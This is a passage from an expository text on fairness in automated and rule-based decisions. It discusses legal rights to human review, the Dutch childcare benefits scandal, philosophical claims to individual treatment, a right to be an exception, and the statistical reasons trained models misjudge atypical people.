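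The duty to listen does not help when a statute fixes the result, because the official then has no discretion. It also does not cover every government power. Lindsay Sandiford, a British woman facing execution in Indonesia for drug smuggling, asked the Foreign Office to pay for a lawyer, but it had a blanket policy against doing so. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that the rule against fettering discretion did not apply, because the power to help her came from the Crown's inherent authority and not from a statute.

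American law lets an agency go further in settling questions in advance. Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid in her early fifties, claimed disability benefits because of a back condition and high blood pressure. Her claim depended on whether someone with her abilities, age, education and experience could do other work that existed in significant numbers in the national economy. Officials used to call an expert witness on jobs in each case, but in 1978 the government replaced much of this testimony with a grid. An administrative judge assessed what Campbell could still do and looked up her combination of characteristics in the grid, which classified her as not disabled.

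In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the use of a grid to decide Social Security disability claims. A judge has to assess each claimant's physical abilities individually because they vary from person to person. But the number of suitable jobs in the country is the same for all similar claimants, so the government need not prove it again at every hearing. Claimants could also present evidence that the grid did not describe their situation.

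This division saves work and still lets people correct mistakes about their own health, but it makes the boundaries between categories very important. Under the same table, a woman with Campbell's limitations, schooling and work history would have qualified at 55. The regulations tell officials not to apply the age categories mechanically to people close to the line, but that does little for someone who is 52. British Oxygen was entitled to argue for an exception to the policy even though its cylinders clearly cost less than £25, while Campbell could argue only that the facts placed her elsewhere in the grid or outside it.

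In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that officials could not refuse disability benefits to children solely because their conditions did not match a list of impairments. Adults who failed a similar comparison received an individual assessment, but children did not. The Court held that this difference broke the statute, which promised children benefits for conditions comparable in severity to those that qualified adults. Officials could still use the list to approve claims quickly.

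### Hardship clauses and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A hardship clause gives officials a choice they would not otherwise have under a statute. Dutch tax law has long had such a clause, which lets the finance minister grant relief from serious unfairness. The 2005 law on income-related benefits, which the tax office also administered, gave officials no comparable power when they recovered childcare benefits.

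The government paid this benefit in advance, and parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax office treated them as having no right to any benefit that year. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, the benefit was to cover €10,000 of it, and a mother could document payments of only €11,000. Reducing the benefit in proportion would have meant reclaiming one-twelfth of it, about €833, but the tax office would have reclaimed the whole €10,000. It also refused affordable repayment plans to many parents whom it labelled grossly negligent or dishonest, and some families lost their homes.

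Recovering money that people were not entitled to is a legitimate aim, and some of these parents had made mistakes, so the law fit these cases badly mainly because it was unduly harsh. In 2020, a parliamentary committee led by Chris van Dam called the affair an unprecedented injustice and blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. Parliament, alarmed about fraud, had passed a strict law. Officials believed it required them to recover the full amount, and the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, agreed for years.

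In October 2019 the Council of State changed its mind and held that the tax office could weigh the consequences and reclaim a smaller amount. Parliament had not amended the relevant wording, so on this reading officials had always had some power to reclaim less. An express hardship clause would have made that power much harder to overlook and given parents something to invoke in court.

The scandal also involved a learned rule, a model that the tax office used from 2013 to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores. Until 2018, one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data-protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the employee who examined a flagged file received no explanation of the score.

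A more accurate model that did not use nationality would have led to checks on fewer innocent families. It would not have helped a mother whose check correctly found €1,000 missing, because the recovery rule came from the law and the tax office's interpretation of it. People reviewed the flagged files, but this did not help these parents either, because the reviewers applied the same all-or-nothing rule.

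The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020, and the tax office now calculates the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent has paid. In 2022 the Council of State announced that it would examine more closely whether official decisions are proportionate. A second parliamentary inquiry nevertheless warned in 2024 that a similar scandal could happen.

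Hardship clauses have weaknesses of their own. Their wording usually confines them to extreme cases, and an official who fears criticism for leniency may never use one. They are also better suited to a rule that unexpectedly hurts a few people than to a rule that harms thousands, as this rule and Robodebt's did.

### Rights to human review

Rights to human review depend on how an organisation made its decision, whereas the requirement in *Woodson* depends on the severity of the punishment and a hardship clause depends on hardship. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, calls this the most important formulation of such a right so far.

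Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice has made the right in Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German bank had refused a woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it had only produced the score and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, Article 22 covers the score even if a bank employee signs the refusal letter.

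In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form she could understand. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. She could hardly contest the decision without such an explanation.

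Guidance from European data-protection regulators says that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. It found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions. Article 22 therefore requires more than a person's formal approval, but it does not oblige an organisation to change its criteria. A loan officer who corrects the income figure on an application has properly reviewed the decision, even if the bank still refuses everyone on a temporary contract.

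Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has now replaced it. The relevant part of the Act came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

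Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it is made without "meaningful human involvement". A firm presumably cannot avoid the safeguards by employing someone to approve every recommendation without looking. But the Act does not use the word "meaningful" when it gives people the right to human intervention after a decision. The word does appear in a special provision for the police, who may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then promptly reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. Ministers can set a higher standard for the ordinary right by regulation. The privacy regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

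The rule for the intelligence services is weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently fall outside the rule if an officer could have intervened, even if that officer never opened the file.

The EU is also considering a change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this would abandon the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automation could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention a formality.

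Member states resisted part of the proposal. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restated the individual's right in its preamble. It also stated that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. This would make it easier for an online lender to automate refusals and offer human review only to those who complain. Member states announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on the final law cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). As of December 2026, the original Article 22 still applies.

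American courts have moved in a similar direction in criminal cases. Huq cites *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computer-generated risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. He also retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official checked the result and found the error.

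Huq nevertheless finds no general justification for a right to a human decision, and would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, the predicted outcome occurs for about 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent risk. Better scores could have spared some Dutch parents an investigation, and a more accurate background check would have helped Taylor. But once the tax office had correctly found a small shortfall, only someone with the authority to reclaim less than the full benefit could help.

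## The claim to be judged as an individual

Some people object to a decision based on group statistics even when the statistics are correct. An employer might know, for example, that young women leave a certain job more often than young men, usually to raise children. In *Differences that Make a Difference*, Hinsch imagines a well-qualified young woman with no such plans who asks the employer not to judge her by her group. Discrimination law would often support her, because the statistic concerns sex. But a bank reasons similarly when it refuses a man a loan because people with similar finances tended to default, and he too can object to being judged by what other people did.

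His complaint assumes that people have a claim to be judged as individuals. Philosophers have found it hard to say what such a claim would involve.

### Schauer's objection

Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that generalising about people is unavoidable and often right. Suppose the employer ignores the statistic and interviews the woman, who says she wants to stay for ten years. The employer can believe her only by assuming that people who say this in interviews usually mean it. A reference from her last manager helps only if managers' references are usually reliable. An "individual" assessment therefore still relies on generalisations, which may be no more accurate than the one about women.

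Schauer also thought that sound generalisations are often as accurate as individual assessments, and that they cost less and treat people more uniformly. He admitted to the Harvard Gazette (2003) that few legal thinkers agreed with him. He thought, for example, that the law could reasonably single out pit bulls because they attack more often than most breeds, even though plenty of them never bite anyone.

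Some generalisations nevertheless bear on a person's case more directly than others. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, discuss a 1994 American case in which someone had sent a package of drugs to two brothers' address. The brothers were Hmong, members of an Asian ethnic group that made up 6 per cent of Minneapolis's population but featured in 95 per cent of its smuggling cases. Suppose the package alone puts the odds of the brothers' guilt at 1 to 1. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, it seems we should multiply those odds by 95/6, or about 16, which would raise the probability of guilt from 50 to about 94 per cent merely because of the brothers' ancestry.

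Di Bello and colleagues object to this calculation because the 95 per cent figure describes smugglers in general, while the court had to decide whether these brothers took part in this shipment. Crimes differ in place, timing and method, so the share of Hmong people among those who commit crimes like this one could be much higher or lower. That share is unknown, so we can't tell what to multiply the odds by. An eyewitness's testimony also depends on generalisations, as Schauer would point out, but it concerns what happened at a particular time and place. Robodebt's officials ignored this difference when they treated a yearly average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

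The argument is weaker against predictions. A judge considering bail wants to know whether the defendant will commit any offence before trial, not one particular offence, and a lender wants to know whether a borrower will default at all. Group statistics address such questions directly. Di Bello and colleagues suggest that this is partly why people object less to profiles in bail hearings than at trials. Most learned rules make such predictions, so the man the bank refused needs a different argument.

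### What treating someone as an individual could mean

In 2011, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a definition that accepts Schauer's point. According to Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, his definition is that one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment is informed by all relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available. Munch and Knudsen apply this to a college admissions officer who throws away an application because the name suggests an ethnic group with a high crime rate. The officer doesn't treat the applicant as an individual, because he had the applicant's CV in front of him and barely looked at it.

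The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson objected that this turns a complaint about a particular kind of disrespect into general advice to be careful with evidence. The same advice would apply to judging a used car. The definition also offers little help to people a careful institution misjudges. Once a bank has considered every record it could reasonably obtain, it has treated the applicant as an individual, even if it then refuses a loan he would have repaid.

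Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, based the duty on respect for autonomy, a person's capacity to direct their own life. He allowed decision-makers to generalise provided that they gave reasonable weight to available evidence of how the person had used that capacity, and did not treat the person's future choices as if someone else had already made them. A lender could then use the default rate in an applicant's neighbourhood, but would also have to consider that she had worked two jobs to pay off an earlier debt.

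Munch and Knudsen reply that someone can violate a person's autonomy while still recognizing their individuality. A kidnapper violates the victim's autonomy, but may know who the victim is and what makes them different. Munch and Knudsen think the complaint is really about agency, which depends on the person's own beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who explains a man's conduct only by his sex describes the social position he acts from but learns nothing about what he meant to do.

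These accounts explain well why stereotypes about people's choices are insulting, but they apply less well to people who are atypical for reasons they did not choose. A patient with a rare illness and a casual worker whose employer keeps changing her shifts may both fit a rule badly, but not because of how they have shaped their lives. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition covers them better, since an illness or a shift pattern is relevant information however it came about.

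In computer science, group fairness means comparing results across groups, for example by checking whether a model approves the same share of men and women. Individual fairness means giving similar people similar results, so it depends on how the designers measure similarity. Binns gives the example of two college applicants with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language. A college might reasonably treat them as equals or rank the second-language speaker higher. Fleisher points out in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that someone must decide what fairness requires before measuring similarity, so the measurement cannot define fairness.

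Individualised justice is more demanding than either of these. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) interprets it strictly, as requiring a decision-maker to set aside what similar cases suggest and be open to kinds of information and reasoning that nobody planned for. Binns concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal.

Taken literally, the ideal is impossible for people too. A loan officer who set aside everything she had learned from earlier borrowers would not know what a missed payment meant. But a loan officer can listen to a reason that is not on any list, as Lord Reid required of officials who apply a policy, whereas a scoring model with fixed inputs has no way to consider it. A language model can at least read a letter that raises any circumstance, so this difference between people and machines is less sharp than it was when Binns wrote.

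### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose making the claim to individual treatment a legal right. At present, a bank can defend its model by showing that it is accurate on average, and the applicant has to explain why that is not good enough. Cen and Raghavan would reverse this presumption where a decision could do serious harm. The decision-maker would have to presume that the model does not suit the person, and could inflict the harm only after taking enough care to be confident that the model does suit them. The care needed depends on the harm, so a trivial decision might need only a cursory look.

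They base the right partly on dignity, meaning respect for what is particular about each person. They also worry about scale. A job applicant whom one manager underrates can try another firm, but if many firms use the same model, they will all underrate her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a similar argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. If several borrowers called Jamila happen to have defaulted, a model may learn to treat the name as a sign of risk. Creel and Hellman do not think such an arbitrary error is wrong in itself, but they think it becomes a moral concern if every lender relies on the same data and no Jamila can borrow anywhere.

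Under this right, a decision-maker must consider individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Individualisation is the extent to which a rule uses relevant facts about the person. A lending model that uses age, address and occupation is more individualised than one that uses only age and address.

Uncertainty can remain high even when a rule is fully individualised. Some of it comes from missing information, which more data may supply, and the rest comes from things nobody can know at the time. A college cannot know which friends a student will make, whether she will need a part-time job, or whether she will choose to work harder than earlier students like her. Cen and Raghavan's extreme example is a proposal to lock up a newborn baby for life because a model predicts that it will one day commit murder. Even if the model used every fact that exists about the baby, most people would agree that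 too much is still unknown to justify the confinement.

The degree of harm determines how much individualisation and certainty the decision-maker needs. Cen and Raghavan give no scale for measuring harm, though they suggest borrowing the GDPR's test of "significant effects" or the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. A later version of their argument, *Outliers Exist* (2023), adds that none of the three considerations automatically outweighs the others.

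A decision can breach this right even if it turns out to be correct. If a court sentenced people by tossing a coin, some of them would get the sentence they deserved, but the court would still have wronged them by deciding that way. A bank that took proper care would not breach the right if it mistakenly refused a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

### A bail refusal

Suppose that police charge Daniel, who is 24, with burglary, and a judge must decide whether to release him until his trial. The main question is whether he will return to court. A risk tool finds 40 past defendants of his age and with his record whom judges released. Since 14 of them missed a hearing, the tool estimates his risk at 35 per cent and labels it high. (Daniel and all these figures are invented.)

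The judge first considers the harm. Daniel could spend three months in jail awaiting trial, and he would probably lose his job as a result. His young daughter also lives with him. Because the harm is serious, the judge has to presume that Daniel may be someone the tool misjudges.

The judge then asks how individualised the estimate is. Daniel's record includes a missed hearing from two years ago. He was in hospital at the time, but the tool has no field for the reason. It also has no information about his job or his daughter. His lawyer can tell the judge about all of this.

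The tool's designers could add employment and family to its inputs, but this might make the estimate less certain. If only five of the 40 past defendants also had a job and a child at home, and one of those five missed a hearing, Daniel's estimated risk would fall to 20 per cent. That estimate would be based on people more like him, but on very few of them. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows how far chance might have distorted such a figure, runs from about 22 to 50 per cent for the group of 40 and from about 4 to 62 per cent for the group of five. Cen and Raghavan make this point about methods that look up the most similar past cases. Models that also learn from partly similar people can lose less certainty when designers add inputs.

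More data could narrow these intervals, but would not show what Daniel will do. Even if exactly 35 per cent of people like him miss a hearing, a judge who detains 100 of them will jail 65 who would have come to court. Cen and Raghavan do not say how certain a judge must be, but they would require the tool to report its uncertainty meaningfully, which the label "high risk" does not do. The judge might well decide this evidence is too weak to justify jail, and release Daniel with text-message reminders of his court dates.

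Suppose the judge relies on the label and refuses bail. Daniel cannot prove this was a mistake, because in jail he has no chance to show that he would have turned up. He can still argue that the court breached his right by ignoring the uncertainty in the score or the facts missing from it.

Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure for such challenges, modelled on American employment discrimination law. Daniel would first have to show that the court failed to consider the harm properly or to justify its use of the score, given how individualised and certain the score was. The authorities could answer that a better procedure would have required significant resources or done disproportionate harm to other people. Daniel could defeat that answer by proposing a workable alternative, such as a tool that reports a range and a short hearing about anything it leaves out.

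This would have helped Eric Loomis, the offender in the Wisconsin case on risk scores, make his argument. He objected that the court had used a score whose method was a trade secret. The judges replied that he could have denied or explained the information that went into the score. Cen and Raghavan think this reply put an unreasonable burden on him and that the court relied too much on the tool's overall accuracy. Confirming that his age and convictions are correct doesn't tell a defendant whether the model suits his case.

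### Too many exceptions and harm to others

If judges had to presume that every defendant in a serious case is an exception, the courts could become unable to function. If nobody can identify the real exceptions in advance, a judge may never be able to rule out that Daniel is one. Cen (2022) answers in *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making* that the right does not make everyone an exception, and that a decision-maker may consider the burden of looking more closely. This makes the right workable but easier to evade. Without a required level of certainty, a court could record that it had considered all three factors and then refuse bail as before, much as an American judge may still sentence a young offender to life without parole after considering his youth.

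Cen and Raghavan also advise decision-makers to choose the less harmful option when they are too uncertain. This advice is clear when the decision can harm only the person being judged. But keeping someone in jail may protect other people, and a college that makes an exception for one applicant may have to turn away another.

The risk at which detention does less harm than release depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a released defendant will do what the court fears. Let *D* be the harm of jailing someone who would have done nothing wrong, and *R* the harm of releasing someone who does what the court fears. Release then has an expected harm of *p* × *R*, and detention an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *D*. Detention has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *R*). If wrongful detention is four times as bad as wrongful release, that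 threshold is 80 per cent. If wrongful release is four times as bad as wrongful detention, it is 20 per cent.

Daniel's 35 per cent risk of missing a hearing therefore favours releasing him, because a missed hearing does far less damage than three months in jail. But a 35 per cent risk that a man will attack his partner again could justify detaining him. In a 2016 study of domestic violence cases, Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes found that about 20 per cent of released defendants were arrested for domestic violence again within two years. They estimated that the figure would have been about 10 per cent if the court had released only those their model predicted would not reoffend. A court that gave every such defendant the benefit of the doubt would leave more victims at risk.

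In Cen and Raghavan's procedure, harm to others comes up mainly as a defence after someone challenges a decision. That harm should count from the start, as Cen's earlier version allows.

The calculation also suggests a narrower role for uncertainty than Cen and Raghavan give it. Because the calculation uses only the probability, an estimate of 35 per cent based on 40 people leads to the same decision as one based on 40,000. The size of the sample matters most when the judge can still find out more. A call to the hospital could change Daniel's estimate considerably, and it would take little effort compared with the burden of three months in jail. When there is nothing more to learn and someone must decide, a wide margin of error does not by itself favour either side.

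### Huq's case for better machines

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision and thinks machines are usually more accurate than people, at least at tasks both can do. American law guarantees each person a procedure that keeps mistakes acceptably rare across all cases, not a correct result.

People may want to take part in decisions about themselves even when doing so doesn't change the result. Huq doubts that this supports a general right, since defendants usually act through lawyers and the law protects their choice of lawyer more than their personal involvement. He also thinks that individual human judgement and mechanical decisions are less distinct than they seem. People build and supervise the machines, so he thinks the real question is when people are involved. Worries about machines' wider effects on society don't persuade him that individuals should have this right either.

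He mentions Flint, Michigan, which used a machine-learning tool to find dangerous water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to public pressure and let people choose where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often. Human discretion can also be unequal. Alex Albright (2019) studied judges who were free to depart from bail recommendations based on risk scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she found that they were more likely to override the recommendation and demand cash bail when the defendant was black.

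These are good reasons not to assume that a human decision will be kinder or more accurate, but they are weaker against Cen and Raghavan, who do not ask for a human decision. A machine could satisfy their right if it properly accounted for its uncertainty, and they name calibration as one way to check how well a rule fits individuals. They disagree with Huq about whether good performance across many cases is enough. If 35 per cent of people with Daniel's score do miss a hearing, Huq would usually be satisfied, provided the system also protected due process, privacy and equality. Cen and Raghavan would still want the court to consider whether the score was a good enough reason to jail Daniel.

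Both proposals are mainly remedies for wrong predictions. Under Cen and Raghavan's right, greater harm calls for greater certainty, but a decision-maker who is certain may go ahead however harsh the result. The right would therefore have done nothing for the Dutch parents who really had failed to document part of their childcare costs. Huq recognises a related limit, since he thinks machines should not make decisions that involve moral judgement. A model may estimate Daniel's risk of missing a hearing very accurately, but someone still has to decide whether that risk justifies separating him from his daughter for three months.

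## How trained models come to misjudge atypical people

Most learned rules come from empirical risk minimisation, a training method that picks the model with the lowest average error over the training data. A model can have a very low average error and still make wrong predictions about everyone in a small group.

### Why a good average can hide a group

Suppose a bank has records of *n* past borrowers. For the first borrower, *x*₁ stands for the details on the application and *y*₁ for what happened to the loan. A model *f* turns the details into a prediction, *f*(*x*₁), and a loss function *L* scores it, for example as 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. Training looks for the model that makes the average loss as small as possible:

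(1/*n*) × [*L*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + *L*(*f*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Each borrower counts equally, so a group affects the average only in proportion to its size. If a model misjudges every member of a group that makes up 2 per cent of the records, and 3 per cent of everyone else, its average error is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 3, or about 4.9 per cent. A second model that misjudges half of the group and 5 per cent of everyone else has an average error of 5.9 per cent. Empirical risk minimisation picks the first model. The bank may not notice the problem because, as Cen and Raghavan point out, accuracy and the other usual measures of performance are also averages.

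Sometimes a model misjudges atypical people because its data doesn't distinguish them from everyone else. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers with irregular income, of whom 900 defaulted and 100 repaid. The 100 who repaid were the seasonal workers, such as fruit pickers who earn most of their money in a few months, but the bank recorded only that each person's income was irregular. Since the records look identical, a model has to treat all the borrowers alike. Refusing everyone would be right in 900 cases and approving everyone in only 100, so training produces a model that refuses everyone. Its accuracy is 90 per cent overall, the highest possible with these records, but 0 per cent for seasonal workers.

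A model that gives probabilities would assign each of these borrowers a 10 per cent chance of repaying. That score is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10 per cent of them repaid, but it is far too low for every seasonal worker.

More data of the same kind would not help, because even with a million borrowers in the same proportions, refusing everyone would still be right nine times out of ten. Giving the seasonal workers' records extra weight in training could at most reverse the decision, so that the bank lent to all 1,000 and lost money on 900. Recording occupation would solve the problem, because a model could then approve the seasonal workers and refuse the others. Real occupations would not separate people so neatly, but even a rough division would help. The bank is unlikely to discover the problem from its own results, since the people it refuses never get a chance to repay.

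### Four sources of exceptions

The seasonal workers made up a tenth of the records, so they were not especially rare. Cen and Raghavan use facts like these to argue for a right to be an exception, and they warn against assuming that exceptions are simply the people who rarely appear in the data. They describe four technical sources of exceptions.

Sampling bias leaves a model with too few examples of some types of people. If a medical condition appears only once in a dataset drawn from the general population, a wrong prediction for that patient barely raises the average error that training minimizes. Collecting more records of people with the condition would help.

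A model has limited capacity when it is too simple for the pattern it has to learn. Suppose a medicine is dangerous for very light and very heavy patients but safe for those in between. A model that can only fit a straight line to risk and weight cannot represent this pattern, and its best line may be almost flat. It would understate the danger for the lightest and heaviest patients no matter how many patients were added to the data, whereas a model that could fit a curve might estimate the risk correctly for everyone.

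Distribution shift occurs when people apply a model to a population that differs from the one in its training data. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a model trained on American criminal cases and used in Britain. British defendants might all be exceptions relative to the training data, even though they are typical in Britain.

The seasonal workers' problem was missing information, which Cen and Raghavan call partial observability. In another of their examples, a computer science department admits graduate students based only on their undergraduate subject and grades, so it may turn away a good applicant who studied something else and then worked in the field for years. Robodebt had the same defect because it used annual income totals, which don't show whether someone had steady pay or worked for half the year.

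### Learning from a single example

Collecting more records is a less practical remedy when there are thousands of kinds of rare case. Many datasets have such a "long tail". A collection of bird photographs, for example, will contain plenty of common species from the usual angles, but many combinations of species, angle and background will appear once or not at all. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that on data like this a model often cannot come close to the best possible accuracy unless it memorises individual examples.

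His measure of memorisation compares models trained with and without a particular record. Suppose models trained with a borrower's record predict her outcome correctly 95 per cent of the time, and models trained without it do so 20 per cent of the time. Her record then has a memorisation score of 0.75. A high score means that the other records were little help in predicting her outcome.

Suppose a bank's 50,000 records include one deep-sea diver, who repaid. If hardly any other diver will ever apply, it makes no difference what the model learns from her. If about one applicant in 50,000 is a diver, memorising her record makes the model more accurate about the rest of them. A single record cannot show which is the case. Each rare type accounts for few applicants, but together rare types can make up a substantial share, so a model that ignores them all loses a good deal of accuracy. The model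 is more accurate if it memorises every such record, including some that will turn out to be useless.

Feldman calculated the increase in errors for a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their type. In a task with ten possible answers, a model that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible model, which is wrong about 15 per cent of the time.

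This way of learning makes an atypical person's treatment depend heavily on the records of similar people before them. If a clerk wrongly recorded that the diver defaulted, a model that memorised her record might refuse the next diver. For a common occupation, hundreds of correct records would outweigh the mistake.

It also conflicts with privacy. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can influence a model, prevents the model from memorising individual outcomes. Feldman cites a 2017 experiment in which the technique reduced accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on an easy set of images and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on a harder one. His theory implies that the loss is greatest for small groups, and that compressing a model so that it needs less computing power can have the same effect.

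Later experiments on images and text support the theory, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), but memorising can make a model worse when many of the recorded outcomes are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) presents evidence that memorised examples can also help a model deal with new combinations of rare features.

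### Errors that better training cannot remove

Some mistakes would remain even with a flexible model and unlimited records. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide a model's average squared error into two parts:

average of (*Y* − *f*(*X*))² = average variance of *Y* among people with the same *X* + average of (*f*(*X*) − *m*(*X*))²

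Here *X* is the recorded information about a person, *Y* is the outcome, *f*(*X*) is the model's prediction and *m*(*X*) is the true average outcome for people with the same recorded information. The variance term is irreducible error, which no model using those inputs can remove. The last term is reducible error, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error. More records or a better training method can lower it.

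If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, the 1,000 borrowers with irregular income have an average outcome of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A poorly trained model that gave them all a score of 0.3 would add a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total error of 0.13. Better training could remove only the 0.04. Recording occupation would remove the 0.09, because everyone within each of the two occupational groups had the same outcome.

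Lundberg and colleagues wanted to know what makes up the irreducible error in predictions about people's lives. They used a study that had followed thousands of American children born around 2000. In an earlier contest, hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the children's school grades at 15 from 12,942 pieces of information collected by the age of nine. The best model achieved an *R*² of 0.19, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect.

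The team then interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades that model had badly misjudged. The main interviewer did not know the predicted or actual grades, so as not to steer the conversation. The team identified three sources of irreducible error:

- Some events happened after the researchers had collected their information. Bella, a happy child with two employed parents, began to struggle after her father died and her mother became depressed. Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but scored 1.75 in a term when he took his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother banned the basement and his grades recovered.
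- Nobody had asked about some important facts. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities for a time, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning and her grandparents' address got her into a better school. She averaged 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.
- Some answers were too crude. Hennessey said at nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. It did not convey that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out. She averaged 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

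These explanations came after the fact, and other children who lost a parent may have kept up their grades. The interviews are better evidence of what the data left out than of what caused each result. They also did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

Adding questions reduces irreducible error but, as in Daniel's bail case, leaves fewer people who match on every answer. Even if all 12,942 answers were yes or no, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived, and the contestants had only 2,121 children to learn from. Data on more children would have reduced learning error without affecting irreducible error.

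A rule can rest on a real difference between groups and still predict individual outcomes poorly. Breen and Seltzer (2026), in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, used 1940 census data such as education, income, race and marital status to predict how long 121,000 American men born in 1910 would live. Men with college degrees lived almost three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling. Yet the best model explained just 1.3 per cent of the variation in individual lifespans. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82, while the men died at ages from 64 to 95. The model did even worse for black men and for men with less education or income. It had no information about the men's health or their lives after 1940, so the result does not rule out more accurate predictions.

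In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) argue that error is "irreducible" only relative to the information researchers have, and that children's lives may become much easier to predict as researchers gain access to administrative records, childhood essays and more powerful models. They distinguish epistemic error, which comes from not knowing enough, from aleatoric error, which is true randomness. Nobody can tell how much of today's error is of each kind, because nobody knows what will be measurable in future. They worry that calling outcomes unpredictable could discourage useful attempts to foresee and prevent harm.

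Lundberg and colleagues had already defined irreducible error relative to a particular task and set of inputs, so the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how much accuracy to expect. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be normal when people use surveys to predict lives years ahead. For someone facing a decision today, the limit that matters is what the institution knows or could reasonably find out. The bank's error about seasonal workers was irreducible only until someone asked about their jobs, but no questionnaire given to Charles at nine could have asked which room he would study in at 15.

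### When every institution makes the same mistake

Trying a second lender helps a misjudged applicant only if that lender makes different mistakes. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse about one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model, all five will refuse one in ten. Researchers call reliance on the same or similar models algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed measuring its effect by dividing the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the models' mistakes were independent.

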